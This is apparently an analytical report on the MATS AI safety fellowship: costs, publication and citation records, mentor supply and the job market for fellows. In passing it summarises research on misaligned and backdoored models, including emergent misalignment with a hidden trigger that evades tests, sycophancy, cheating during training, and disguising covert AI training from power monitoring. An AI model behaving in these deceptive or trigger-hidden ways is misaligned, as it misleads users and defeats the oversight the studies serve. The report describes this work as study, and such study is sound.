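| 25% | 56 | $101,000 | $163,000 to $224,000 |
| 50% | 38 | $152,000 | $244,000 to $336,000 |
| 75% | 19 | $304,000 | $488,000 to $672,000 |

The evidence from AI Safety Camp and from fellows' own alternatives makes the 50% and 75% rows more likely than the 25% row, but it isn't strong enough to show which of those two is right. The cost at 75% is double the cost at 50%.

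Arb Research estimated that AI Safety Camp spends $12,000 to $30,000 for each additional researcher, far less than any figure in the table. But many of those people need more training before anyone will hire them, and they may get it from a fellowship. Arb also estimated that funding an existing safety researcher costs about $80,000 a year. If half of MATS fellows would have entered the field anyway, each additional researcher through MATS costs as much as three or four years of that funding. MATS is then the better use of money only if the new researcher stays longer than that, does equally good work and is paid by someone else.

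The table leaves out the benefit of bringing people in sooner. In the 50% case, every 100 fellows include about 38 who would have entered the field anyway, and if each arrives six months earlier, the field gains 19 years of research. About 38 more enter only because of the fellowship, and if each stays for ten years, they add about 375 years. Earlier arrivals would add more research than these extra researchers only if more than 95% of placed fellows would have entered anyway, or more than about 86% if only the next three years count.

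## What research do fellows produce, and did its quality hold as cohorts grew?

Most fellows write research papers with their mentors, often on how to test, monitor or train AI models. By December 2026, MATS counted more than 215 publications by its fellows, with over 17,000 citations. There is no clear sign that quality fell as the programme grew, but the evidence so far is weak. Mentors' ratings held steady from summer 2024 to winter 2026, but cohorts stayed about the same size over that period, and fellows in the latest cohorts have had little time to publish.

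### What the totals measure

| | Publications | Citations | Citations per publication | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | over 150 | over 7,400 | 49 | 37 |
| Mid-2026 | over 200 | over 12,300 | 62 | – |
| December 2026 | over 215 | over 17,000 | 79 | 59 |

The first row comes from MATS's call for summer 2026 applicants, the second from a notice MATS sent to a mailing list for language researchers, and the third from its current application page.

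An h-index is the largest number h for which h publications have at least h citations each. MATS's h-index of 59 means that its fellows have written 59 papers with at least 59 citations each. The measure is usually applied to one person's career. UConn Today's *Management Professor John E. Mathieu Reaches Rare Scholarly Milestone* (2026), for example, reports that a professor reached 100. MATS's figure pools the work of several hundred people over about four years, so it isn't comparable with an individual's.

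In about a year, citations rose by 130% and publications by 43%. New papers take time to collect citations, so most of the 9,600 extra citations probably went to papers that already existed in 2025, and the total would have risen sharply even if the fellows of 2026 had published nothing.

The h-index also gives a lower limit on how concentrated the citations are. The roughly 156 papers outside the top 59 can have at most 59 citations each, or 9,204 together. That leaves at least 7,800 for the top 59, so 27% of the papers have at least 46% of the citations. The real share is probably much higher. If the other papers averaged 15 citations each, the top 59 would have 86%.

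One 2023 paper on interpretability (the study of how models work internally) has 1,062 citations, about 6% of the total. A later paper on the same method has 53 citations, so it would fall just outside the top 59.

The first four MATS cohorts, with about 157 fellows, account for around two fifths of the programme's citations, unless its publication tracker missed many papers. The May 2026 tracker implies about 6,800 citations for the five later cohorts, from winter 2023-24 to winter 2026, even counting a paper once for every fellow who co-wrote it. The programme's total at the time was probably between 11,000 and 12,300.

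### Three results

A basic obstacle to understanding language models is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One suspected reason is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) tried to recover those combinations by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the model's internal activity from a large set of features, with only a few active at a time.

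These features scored higher on an automated test of interpretability than those from other methods. In a task where the model has to work out who receives something in a sentence, the features also let the researchers locate the causes of the model's answer more precisely than earlier methods had. The MATS fellow, Hoagy Cunningham, was the first of five authors.

Later fellows also worked on sparse autoencoders. It is hard to tell whether a sparse autoencoder has found the right features, because nobody has a list of the right features for ordinary language. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues instead used models trained on board games, where researchers can say what a good method should find. Three of the nine authors were fellows.

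Two leading teams have since changed direction. In December 2025 Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to work with a more direct use in safety. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at Anthropic, from trying to break models down completely into interpretable components towards work likely to matter within about 18 months. Sparse autoencoders are still used as a tool, but a thousand citations are only evidence that a paper started a busy line of research, whether or not that research achieved its original aim.

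The second result comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which found that models further trained to write insecure code without warning the user also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. They gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and asserted that AI should enslave humans. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and an open model from the Qwen family, though even those models sometimes behaved normally.

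The researchers then looked for the cause. The wider misbehaviour didn't appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone couldn't explain it. They also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. Those models misbehaved only after the trigger, so tests without it would have missed the problem. The researchers left a full explanation to future work.

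Others quickly built on this. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reproduces the effect with other training data, with reinforcement learning and in models without safety training, and uses sparse autoencoders to look for the mechanism. By September 2026 another MATS fellow, Chen Yueh-Han, was working with three colleagues on predicting such failures from the training data before training begins. Leading models did poorly when asked directly for a forecast, but a method that combined a model's reading of the data with past failure rates performed well above chance.

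Daniel Tan, the fellow on the original paper, was second of eight authors, so Tan's share of the work is harder to judge than Cunningham's.

The third result is from governance. Countries that agreed to limit AI training would need a way to detect cheating, and electricity use is one of the few things an inspector could measure from outside the computers. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), MATS fellows Tom Kimpson and Emlyn Graham, with Mauricio Baker, calculated how much hidden computation a record of power use would fail to rule out. For one common type of AI chip, the worst case was 116% of the declared machine's capacity, so power readings alone would be of little use. The hiding strategies they examined could conceal at least 41%. If the inspector could also rerun the declared work, the worst-case figure fell to 5.9% in the most restricted case.

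Two weeks later the same three researchers published *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, which reported more encouraging results on a narrower question. Training repeats the same steps, so its power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The researchers tested a method that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. Of eight disguises, only drastically varying the amount of work in each step was effective. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a day. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing power for the same result. The detection figures all come from simulated data centres, so the method still needs to be tested on a real one.

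### How much of the credit belongs to mentors?

MATS's research page lists 17 papers from mid-September to mid-November 2026 with a fellow among the authors. A fellow is first author on 14 of them. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work, which suggests that fellows do most of the hands-on work on these papers. Fellows fill 28 of the 83 author places, about a third, so a typical paper has one or two fellows and about three other authors.

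But some of the best-known papers had only one fellow among many authors. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that five AI assistants consistently told users what they wanted to hear, and that the human ratings used in training partly rewarded this. One of its 19 authors, Meg Tong, was a fellow. MATS also lists RE-Bench, METR's test of how well AI agents do research engineering, among research related to its summer 2024 cohort, and one of that paper's 23 authors was a fellow. If MATS counts such papers like any other, it adds all their citations to its total. Dividing the sycophancy paper's citations equally among its authors would give MATS about 5% of them.

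Author lists also don't show who had the idea. A mentor who has spent years on a problem may give a fellow a question likely to lead to a paper, and that choice can matter more than months of experiments. The same mentors might have written similar papers with other junior colleagues. Most former fellows in the 2024 survey thought their publication might not have happened without MATS, but nobody asked their mentors the same question.

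Alexander Turner has written papers with fellows since at least 2023, and his work shows how the roles can change. He was first author of a 2023 paper on steering models by altering their internal activity, and three of the seven authors were fellows. On an October 2026 paper about stopping models from learning to cheat during training, the first three authors are fellows, and Turner and Alex Cloud come last. The later arrangement looks more like a research group, in which senior people supply the direction and fellows run the project.

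### Do fellowships widen the range of research?

In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg (2026) collects projects and mentor streams from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and treats each project as a bet on where the next researchers should work. Senior people make most of these bets at these programmes. SPAR's mentors write the project descriptions before anyone applies, and AI Safety Camp forms teams around projects it has already selected.

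The projects still vary widely. On SPAR's list for spring 2026, one project, led by Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun at Berkeley, tries to detect deception from a model's internal activity and stop it before the model acts. Another studies other kinds of regulation for lessons on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could help someone make a dangerous virus. AI Safety Camp has a project to start a YouTube channel of short videos.

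At MATS, the mix of topics has changed since 2023. According to MATS's *Summer 2023*, about a third of that cohort's projects were on evaluations and demonstrations of what models can do, and a fifth were on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out in detail how a model computes its answers. The 17 papers from autumn 2026 include studies of attacks by AI agents, leaks of medical data, failures in groups of AI agents and possible routes to AI-assisted terrorism. Only one is mainly about how a model works internally, and two others rely heavily on a model's internal activity. Interpretability's share may therefore have fallen, to 6% if only the first paper counts, or hardly changed, at 18% if all three do.

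Most of this breadth comes from having more mentors, rather than from fellows departing from their mentors' agendas. In summer 2023, 15 mentors covered 12 research areas. MATS therefore shapes the range of research mainly by choosing mentors. It says it does this using expert opinions of different research directions, which it seeks from people with a range of views about AI risk. This guards against one school of thought taking over, but an idea that no established researcher supports still has little chance. New tracks also bring in different kinds of mentor. According to MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research*, mentors in the Founding & Field-Building track include people who run organisations, such as Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact.

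GovAI gives fellows more freedom by letting them choose their own topics. According to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025), some of that summer's fellows moved into new subjects while others extended earlier work. This freedom may be partly due to the kind of research fellows do. A policy fellow can start on a new question with a library and some interviews, but a technical fellow with twelve weeks saves a lot of time by using a mentor's existing code and methods.

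A fellowship can still be worthwhile if its fellows follow their mentors' agendas, since many good research questions have too few people working on them. But if a mentor's direction is mistaken, every fellow in the stream will have spent months on it, and some will build their early careers on it.

### Did quality fall as MATS grew?

MATS asks mentors to rate each fellow on skill in the subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the programme's mission. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* averages the four ratings, and its publication tracker shows how many fellows have published. The table's publication figures combine fellows who did only the main programme with those who also did the extension.

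| Cohort | Mean rating out of 10 | Rated 8 or higher | Published at least once by May 2026 | Mean citations per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023-24 | – | – | 33 of 51 (65%) | 44 |
| Summer 2024 | 7.20 | 22% | 57 of 75 (76%) | 35 |
| Winter 2024-25 | 7.34 | 33% | 56 of 73 (77%) | 16 |
| Summer 2025 | 7.16 | 25% | 57 of 96 (59%) | 7 |
| Winter 2026 | 7.52 | 40% | 12 of 87 (14%) | 2 |

The ratings did not decline. MATS concludes that they were "remarkably stable" and that 25 to 35% of fellows scored at least 8, but its table gives a range of 22 to 40%. MATS also finds no clear improvement in winter 2026, when it first reviewed some applications centrally. Yet the mean rose by 0.36 points from the previous cohort, and the share rated 8 or higher rose from 25% to 40%. Given how widely the ratings vary, chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large between two groups of about 100,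 although this is the largest of six possible comparisons. Better selection or more generous mentors could explain the rise.

Stable ratings are also weak evidence about how growth affects quality, because cohort size didn't grow much across these four cohorts. Mentors rated 95 fellows in the first, then 76, 106 and 93. MATS expanded from about 60 fellows to about 90 just before this period, and to 120 just after it. The analysis dates from May 2026, when the 120 had just started, so it has no ratings for them.

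The ratings have other weaknesses. Mentors choose and supervise their own fellows, so a low score reflects partly on the mentor. Mentors may also judge fellows against others they have recently worked with, so the average could stay near 7 even if the typical fellow became weaker or stronger.

The four ratings also overlap too much to serve as separate checks. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that a single underlying score accounts for 60 to 69% of the variation in each cohort's ratings, compared with about 25% if the four were unrelated. A mentor who finds a fellow committed and pleasant to work with may therefore also rate the fellow's research higher.

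The obvious second measure of quality is the score reviewers give the research plans that fellows write partway through the programme, but these scores barely correlate with mentors' ratings. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations of 0.23 for winter 2024-25, 0.11 for summer 2025 and 0.06 for winter 2026, where 1 would mean that both measures put the fellows in the same order and 0 that the two orders were unrelated. The plan scores were no better at predicting who would publish. Some disagreement is natural because a plan covers only the first part of a project, but correlations this low mean that at least one of the two measures is a poor guide to the quality of a fellow's research. The plan scores also can't show a trend over time, because MATS changed the marking scheme and the average went from about 80 in one cohort to 2.8 in the next.

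Publications don't depend on the mentor's opinion, but they take time. According to MATS, the summer 2024 fellows had about two years to publish, while the winter 2026 fellows had about six months. This difference alone could explain the fall from 76% to 14% and the drop in citations.

The earlier cohorts allow a fairer comparison. Fellows from winter 2023-24 had the most time to publish, yet a smaller share of them had published than in either of the next two cohorts. If growth from about 60 fellows to about 90 had seriously lowered quality, that share would more likely have fallen. More fellows taking the extension doesn't fully explain the rise, because between winter 2023-24 and winter 2024-25 the share who had published rose both among fellows who didn't take it (from 54% to 70%) and among those who did (from 76% to 80%). Each group had only 25 to 50 people, so these increases could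 be due to chance, but there is no sign of a decline.

Having at least one publication is weak evidence of the quality of a fellow's work, but a paper at a leading machine learning conference has at least passed competitive review. In MATS's late 2025 survey of former fellows, 7 of the 10 respondents from winter 2023-24 had such a paper, compared with 10 of 23 from summer 2024, 9 of 30 from winter 2024-25 and 6 of 33 from summer 2025. This steep fall may partly reflect how little time later cohorts had to publish, since review takes months and the summer 2025 fellows had barely finished the main programme. Respondents also chose to reply, so they may not represent their cohorts, and only 3 of the 10 from summer 2023 reported such a paper, although they had had even longer to publish.

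A better test would compare cohorts after the same interval, for instance by counting the papers each had accepted at leading conferences within 18 months of finishing the programme. The summer 2026 cohort, the first with 120 places, will reach that point in early 2028, by which time MATS will have admitted several more cohorts of the same size.

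## Is mentors' time the limit on growth?

Mentors' time only partly limits growth. MATS turns away most of the people who offer to mentor, so a lack of volunteers doesn't limit how many fellows it takes. Experienced mentors with time to spare are much scarcer, and former fellows will add to their number slowly. If 5% of fellows can supervise others three years later, a programme with 360 fellows a year produces 18 new mentors a year.

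### What a mentor provides

Grants can pay for a newcomer's time, office and computing power, but good judgment about which question deserves three months of work is harder to buy. Rocket and colleagues report that in winter 2023-24, mentors most often shaped a fellow's project without dictating it, though some assigned a topic or offered a list. One fellow thought their research would have been far less valuable without their mentor's advice on what to pursue.

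Mentors also correct projects that are going wrong, and fellows gradually learn to do this themselves. Ryan Kidd of MATS told Haimes, who hosts the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that he had read a lot about teaching research taste but found no solid method. People acquire it mainly by forming a hypothesis, testing it, working out what went wrong and trying again. Haimes compared this to a PhD, where the student learns mostly by doing research and the supervisor prevents bad habits.

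Finally, a mentor can give a reference that employers trust. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that they relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a researcher they knew. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because every professor praises their students. A mentor who has supervised several fellows can compare a new one with the others, but the comparison helps only if the employer already respects the mentor.

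Fellows also learn from each other. In MATS's 2024 survey of former fellows, 72% called mentorship either the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said one of these things about their peers. Learning from peers takes none of a mentor's time, and a larger cohort has more peers to learn from.

### What mentoring costs the mentor

Fellows in winter 2023-24 reported that their mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with them, and an average of three. At three hours a week, each fellow takes 30 hours of a mentor's time over ten weeks. A mentor who met three fellows separately would spend nine hours a week on them, nearly a quarter of a 40-hour week. Choosing fellows also takes time. One mentor, who knew an applicant personally, scored every applicant in a spreadsheet to avoid favouritism and found it slow work for little benefit.

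At three hours a week per fellow, a cohort of 120 takes 360 hours of mentors' time each week, equivalent to nine full-time researchers. That is a small part of the field, but the hours come from people whose own research is in demand. In the survey by Rocket and colleagues, 74% of mentors said they would otherwise have spent the time on the same projects they pursued outside MATS. 95% said taking one more fellow would slow their own projects, and 20% said it would reduce their time with their other fellows.

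Mentors' survey answers about the value of research management also imply that they valued an hour of their own time at about $690 on average. At that rate, thirty hours would be worth about $20,700, more than the $19,200 stipend for summer 2027. At most 15 mentors contributed to the average, so one or two high answers could have raised it a lot.

Some mentors benefit from the time they give. One credited MATS with a line of research on steering models through their internal activity. Another, Vanessa Kosoy, hired a researcher from an earlier cohort. But many fewer mentors than expected said that MATS had advanced their own research agenda. Rocket and colleagues think first-time mentors had hoped for more than the program could deliver in ten weeks. Mentors still rated their likelihood of recommending MATS to other researchers at 8.2 out of 10.

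### Are there too few mentors?

Kidd told Haimes that mentorship is still the main bottleneck in AI safety. In the same interview, he said that 275 people had applied to mentor in summer 2026 and that MATS had rejected about 80% of them.

Both statements can be true if the shortage is of very good mentors. For winter 2024-25, MATS generally accepted prospective mentors whom its expert advisers rated at least 7 out of 10, and took some rated between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. It accepted 38 of the 87 who applied. Some of those mentors took fewer fellows than MATS offered, and MATS couldn't find enough other mentors to fill the gap, so it ended up with 77 fellows instead of 80.

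However, MATS chose the cut-off partly to fit the number of places, so it wasn't a fixed standard. Kidd estimates that at least 100 of the prospective mentors MATS has turned down were good enough, and he has passed their names to other programmes. Mentors who applied for winter 2024-25 wanted about 2.6 fellows each, so 100 more mentors could supervise around 260. MATS could therefore have grown a lot without going below Kidd's minimum, although its advisers would probably have rated the extra mentors lower than those it accepted.

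How much that matters depends on how much mentors differ. According to the 2024 survey of former fellows, the less valuable mentors generally had little time or mentoring experience, while the most valuable had more of both and included several safety researchers at leading AI companies. One fellow from winter 2023-24 said they met a remote mentor for only 20 to 30 minutes a week near the end of the fellowship and got almost no help with the project between meetings. MATS's account of how it selects mentors doesn't compare the advisers' ratings of mentors with how the fellows did, so it is unclear how much worse a fellow would do with a mentor rated 6 instead of 8.

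*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published writing on hiring in the field, reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, even though many also accept under 3% of applicants. More mentors would not help the fellowships with unfilled places unless staff also found more applicants they considered good enough.

### What the number of fellows per mentor leaves out

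Mentors at MATS have become much more plentiful relative to fellows, at least by headcount. The program had 4.0 fellows per mentor in summer 2023, about 3.2 in winter 2023-24, 2.3 in summer 2024, 2.0 in winter 2024-25 and 1.7 in summer 2025. The plan for summer 2026 works out to 1.2.

The last figure may be misleading. If MATS rejected 80% of 275 mentor applicants, it accepted about 55. That matches the "50, 60 research mentors" Kidd mentioned in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview from when applications for fellows were open. But the MATS programme page gives 100. MATS may have recruited more mentors later, or the 100 may include colleagues who joined an accepted mentor's stream. With 55 mentors, the ratio would be 2.2, about the same as in 2024.

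The average number of fellows per mentor can also fall while the typical fellow gets less attention. The median fellow shared a mentor with one other fellow in summer 2024 and with two others the next winter, although the overall ratio had dropped. Some mentors had taken on three to five fellows each, and these large streams count for more in the median because they contain more of the fellows. MATS also counted co-mentors as one mentor when it measured stream sizes, but separately in the ratio.

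Co-mentors do not all do the same amount of work. In MATS's shared megastream, each project has a primary mentor who makes the main decisions. Other mentors come to meetings when needed, though some are as involved as the primary mentor. Adding a second mentor who rarely attends halves the ratio of fellows to mentors without giving the fellow much more help.

The programmes also share many mentors. Some mentors in winter 2023-24 said they would otherwise have mentored for another programme, perhaps meaning the Astra Fellowship. Adding up the mentor lists of all twenty or so fellowships would count shared mentors more than once, and a new fellowship may take some of its mentors from an older one.

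### How programmes make mentors' time go further

#### Research managers

MATS first tried research management in autumn 2023 with the fellows of Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic. Every week a staff member asked each fellow how the project was going, what was holding it up, whether they needed more computing power and whether they had feedback for Perez. The staff member then sent Perez a summary. Perez said the summaries provided almost all the value of one-to-one check-ins, and MATS extended the service to most of the next cohort.

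| Winter 2023-24 | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of recommending research management, out of 10 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| Median extra work accomplished | 10% | 10% |
| Median extra productive hours over ten weeks | 10 | 4 |
| Median grant they would accept in its place | $1,000 | $3,000 |

By these estimates, research managers help fellows more than they free up mentors. A mentor who spends three hours a week on each of three fellows gives them 90 hours over the programme, so four extra hours would add less than 5%. In total, fellows reported about 1,200 extra productive hours and mentors 130. 57% of mentors told Rocket and colleagues that they probably wouldn't have done the research manager's work themselves. Most of the help that managers gave those mentors' fellows would therefore otherwise have been missing.

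Some of that help depends on the manager being someone other than the mentor. Mentors influence whether a fellow continues in the programme, so fellows may hide problems from them. One mentor said that without the manager, they would have noticed their fellow's difficulties much later or not at all. Research management was less useful for people who could already manage a project, and one experienced researcher saw little need for it. Among mentors with a research manager, 40% thought the manager could use more research experience.

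Research management mattered more during the extension, when mentors were less involved. In its review of the 2024 extension, MATS also found that some junior fellows didn't know what to ask their managers for, and that fellows wanted managers to be more proactive so that nobody was overlooked. Research management is also hard to expand, because *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists research managers among the hardest people to find. They don't have to be outstanding researchers, though, so programmes can recruit them from a wider group.

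#### Group streams

Group meetings save mentors more time. On the summer 2026 programme page, Arthur Conmy offers a one-hour group meeting each week, with extra individual meetings as needed. A stream on the theory of trustworthy AI offers each fellow a weekly hour alone with the mentor, plus a two-hour group meeting. With five fellows, Conmy's format takes one scheduled hour a week, compared with seven for the other stream.

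Group meetings don't suit everyone. One mentor in winter 2023-24 switched to individual meetings after a research manager passed on feedback from the fellows.

Other streams rely on colleagues as well as the mentor. At the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit, a typical fellow spends about a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning about their work. In the megastream, some teams meet daily without a mentor. Fellows there also try out projects for about a week before stating their preferences, which should help them avoid using a mentor's time on a project that doesn't suit them.

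#### Former fellows

Former fellows take over some of the work that needs less experience. In winter 2023-24, ten of them marked the research plans, and several led weekly discussions about AI safety strategy. Fellows had mixed opinions of the discussions. About half wanted fewer, and many wanted the leaders to guide the conversation more firmly. The format and the readings were partly to blame, so it is unclear how well the former fellows led.

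Kidd says many fellows have also mentored at AI Safety Camp or SPAR, either during MATS or straight after an extension. Mentoring there is less demanding, so fellows can practise supervising before they lead a stream at MATS.

#### Choosing mentors carefully

MATS can also get more from a limited number of places by giving them to better mentors. To help choose mentors for winter 2024-25, it listed about 100 possible advisers and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. At least three advisers reviewed each mentor application, except one that came in late. MATS also used ratings from research managers and former fellows to decide how many fellows to give returning mentors. For summer 2026, it had about 30 advisers. It accepted roughly the top tenth of mentor applicants outright, rejected the bottom 40%, and judged the rest on past ratings, merit and the need for a range of topics.

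Vetting takes up senior researchers' time too. The advisers have included Neel Nanda, Buck Shlegeris and Perez, who all mentor at MATS. MATS didn't count their ratings of themselves. At first it didn't publish the advisers' names, and one reader objected that statistics about where they worked gave outsiders no way to check the process. MATS later named ten of the 12.

Careful selection also brings in money. Kidd told Haimes that he based the panel on the experts Coefficient Giving would itself consult, and that the foundation increased its funding because it liked the system.

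### How many mentors can former fellows supply?

If 360 fellows finish each year, as they would with three MATS cohorts of 120, and 5% of them can supervise others three years later, the field gains 18 mentors a year from former fellows. If each mentor takes two fellows a year, the programme needs 180 mentors, so the first 18 increase the number by 10%.

The new mentors can then train more fellows, some of whom become mentors in turn. If nobody stops mentoring, the number of mentors follows this rule:

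mentors this year = mentors last year + (share who can supervise × 2 × mentors *d* years ago)

Here *d* is the delay in years, and 2 is the number of fellows per mentor. If the number of mentors grows at a steady yearly rate *g*, then

(1 + *g*)^(*d* − 1) × *g* = 2 × share who can supervise.

With a share of 5% and a delay of three years, *g* is 8.5%. It is below 10% because this year's new mentors come from a cohort three years ago, when the programme was smaller. Other assumptions give these results:

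| Share who can supervise | New mentors a year from 360 fellows | Yearly growth, 1-year delay | 3-year delay | 5-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7 | 4.0% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 18 | 10.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 36 | 20.0% | 15.1% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 72 | 40.0% | 25.4% | 19.6% |

The share of fellows who become mentors affects growth more than the delay before they do. With a three-year delay, doubling the share from 5% to 10% adds 6.6 percentage points to yearly growth. With a 5% share, cutting the delay from three years to one adds 1.5 points. MATS cohorts grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2026. If all new mentors were former fellows, one in five fellows would have to become a mentor within a year to sustain that rate.

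No one has published a count of how many former fellows have become mentors, but 5% is a reasonable guess. At least four of the 89 fellows from summer 2022 and winter 2022-23 later mentored at MATS: Jessica Rumbelow, Jesse Hoogland, Asa Cooper Stickland and Marius Hobbhahn. That is 4.5%, and the real share is probably higher because these are only the easiest cases to identify. The first three were mentoring within two years, so three years may be too long a delay for the strongest fellows. MATS could provide a better estimate by publishing how many of its current mentors are former fellows.

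Mentors' opinions suggest a higher figure. In winter 2023-24, they thought 9 of the 56 fellows they assessed (16%) could found a research organisation within a year. If everyone who could do that could also supervise, 360 fellows would produce about 58 mentors a year. But some of them would start organisations instead of mentoring, and mentors may be too optimistic about people they chose themselves.

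The model also leaves out mentors who stop, which makes a large difference. If 10% of the 180 mentors stopped each year, the 18 new ones would only replace those who left. Seven of the 23 mentors at MATS in winter 2023-24 had mentored there before, so at least eight of the previous summer's 15 didn't return that winter, though some may only have taken a break.

So far, most new mentors have come from outside the fellowships. Of the 16 who were new to MATS in winter 2023-24, only three are known to have been fellows. Experience may also let existing mentors take on more people. One mentor from that winter planned to supervise two or three interns the next summer instead of one or two, and thought MATS had brought this forward by three to six months. In the model, raising fellows per mentor from two to three increases yearly growth from 8.5% to 12%, if fellows learn as much with a smaller share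 of their mentor's time.

MATS hopes to grow much faster than that. According to BlueDot Impact, which interviewed Kidd for its podcast, MATS has grown from 15 fellows to 175 and plans to grow tenfold again. At two fellows each, 1,750 fellows a year would need 875 mentors, more than the 600 or so people Stephen McAleese counted in technical AI safety in 2025. If the number of mentors grew by 8.5% a year from 180, MATS would take about 19 years to reach 875. If every mentor took two fellows in each of three cohorts a year, MATS would need only about 290 mentors, but each would supervise fellows for most of the year.

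## Are there jobs for the people the fellowships train?

Many fellows find work in AI safety, but there are too few permanent research posts for most of them to move straight into one. The field's best-known job board lists perhaps 650 research posts a year, while around 2,000 newcomers a year do a research fellowship. Employers are also short of experienced researchers, whom fellowships need as mentors, so many employers can't take on more juniors even when they have the money. Good managers and operations staff seem harder to find than researchers. Some former fellows have created jobs by founding organisations.

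### Why employers with money don't hire more juniors

In late 2025, John Teichman conducted 23 interviews with employers and funders for MATS. The interviewees worked at AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety companies, think tanks, government bodies and foundations. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field. It combined the answers into general impressions, so the results don't show how many people held each view. Only a minority of the interviews covered governance. MATS also stands to benefit from the finding that employers value fellowships.

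The main problem that emerged was a shortage of senior people who can supervise. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors well. An organisation with two senior researchers who can each supervise three people can make good use of only six juniors, even if a grant would pay for ten. It may do better to keep the rest of the money until it finds someone who can set a research agenda and work alone. Organisations in this position turn down promising juniors because nobody has time to train them.

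Some larger organisations had the opposite problem. They had supervisors to spare but couldn't get internal approval for more staff.

AI companies also have safety jobs that fellows can rarely get. Engineers in these jobs build successful research ideas into products, making sure that a change which reduces harmful answers doesn't make the model worse at coding or following instructions. People can't learn this work outside the companies, which mostly fill the jobs with engineers they already employ. Fellows have a better chance at research jobs, where people test new ideas, and these do come up. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) advertised several posts across all the areas that Google DeepMind's safety and alignment team works on.

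In governance, the interviewees found that many technically strong candidates didn't know how government works, for example which agencies exist or how officials make policy. They wanted fellows to spend time in a congressional office, an agency or a think tank instead of writing a policy report on their own.

### How long should a trial last?

Employers put a lot of weight on having worked with a candidate because a bad hire wastes supervision as well as salary. A fellowship lets them work with a candidate for months at a funder's expense.

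Some interviewees thought three months was too short. A fellow can finish a good project without being able to work independently if the mentor chooses a good question and catches every mistake. Whether the fellow can work independently becomes clear only when the mentor steps back. At MATS this happens mostly during the extension, so the extension is probably a better test of independence than the main programme.

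Others wanted four-week trials purely for hiring. According to MATS, employers could then screen four to five times as many candidates, though the candidates would produce less research. Only three four-week trials fit into a twelve-week programme, so employers would also have to take more people at once to reach that number. A month is long enough to see whether someone works well with a particular team and its tools, but it probably won't show whether they can run their own project, which employers short of supervisors most need to know.

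The interviewees also suggested that mentors write a standard report on each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would cost much less than a longer trial. But mentors' existing ratings at MATS mostly reflect one overall impression, so an employer may learn little more from separate scores than whether the mentor thought highly of the fellow. Written examples of what the fellow did without help would be more useful.

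### How many research posts are there?

Nobody keeps a full count of vacancies, but the charity 80,000 Hours runs a job board that covers much of the field. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analysed the board's AI safety and security posts from March 2023 to March 2026. The board tags each post with the main skills it requires, and 43% of the posts analysed had a research tag.

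| Employer | Posts in three years | Posts with a research tag | Research posts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 229 | 196 (86%) | 65 |
| Public institutions | 386 | 186 (48%) | 62 |
| AI companies | 645 | 239 (37%) | 80 |
| Non-profits | 440 | 205 (47%) | 68 |
| Unclassified, including many small companies | 1,954 | 745 (38%) | 248 |
| All | 3,654 | 1,571 (43%) | 524 |

AI companies required information security skills in 49% of their posts, more often than they required research skills. The UK AI Security Institute alone advertised 215 of the 386 posts at public institutions.

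The current yearly number is probably above the three-year average. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) gives an average of 63 AI-related posts a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024. If both sources count the same kinds of posts, about 1,790 of Zurek's 3,654 posts date from January 2025 or later, which is about 125 a month. That makes 1,500 a year, including about 650 research posts if 43% are for research.

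Excluding repeat fellows, the projection for 2026 is about 1,750 to 2,200 new fellows, or roughly three for each advertised research post. Even if employers filled every post with a new fellow, about two thirds of the new fellows would not get one. They also have to compete with earlier fellows, people with doctorates, and engineers from industry.

If MATS takes 360 fellows a year and 75% of them go on to work in AI safety, its fellows alone will need about 270 positions a year, equal to two fifths of the research posts on the board. Some of these positions will be doctoral places or self-employed research on a grant, but fellows from less selective programmes may still struggle to find one.

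Many of the advertised posts also require experience. According to 80,000 Hours, most are for people with either one to four or five to nine years of professional experience, and few are entry-level. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) covers the 69 posts open at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6% (about four) were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46% had senior titles. Eleven posts specified a minimum number of years of experience, and the median minimum was four.

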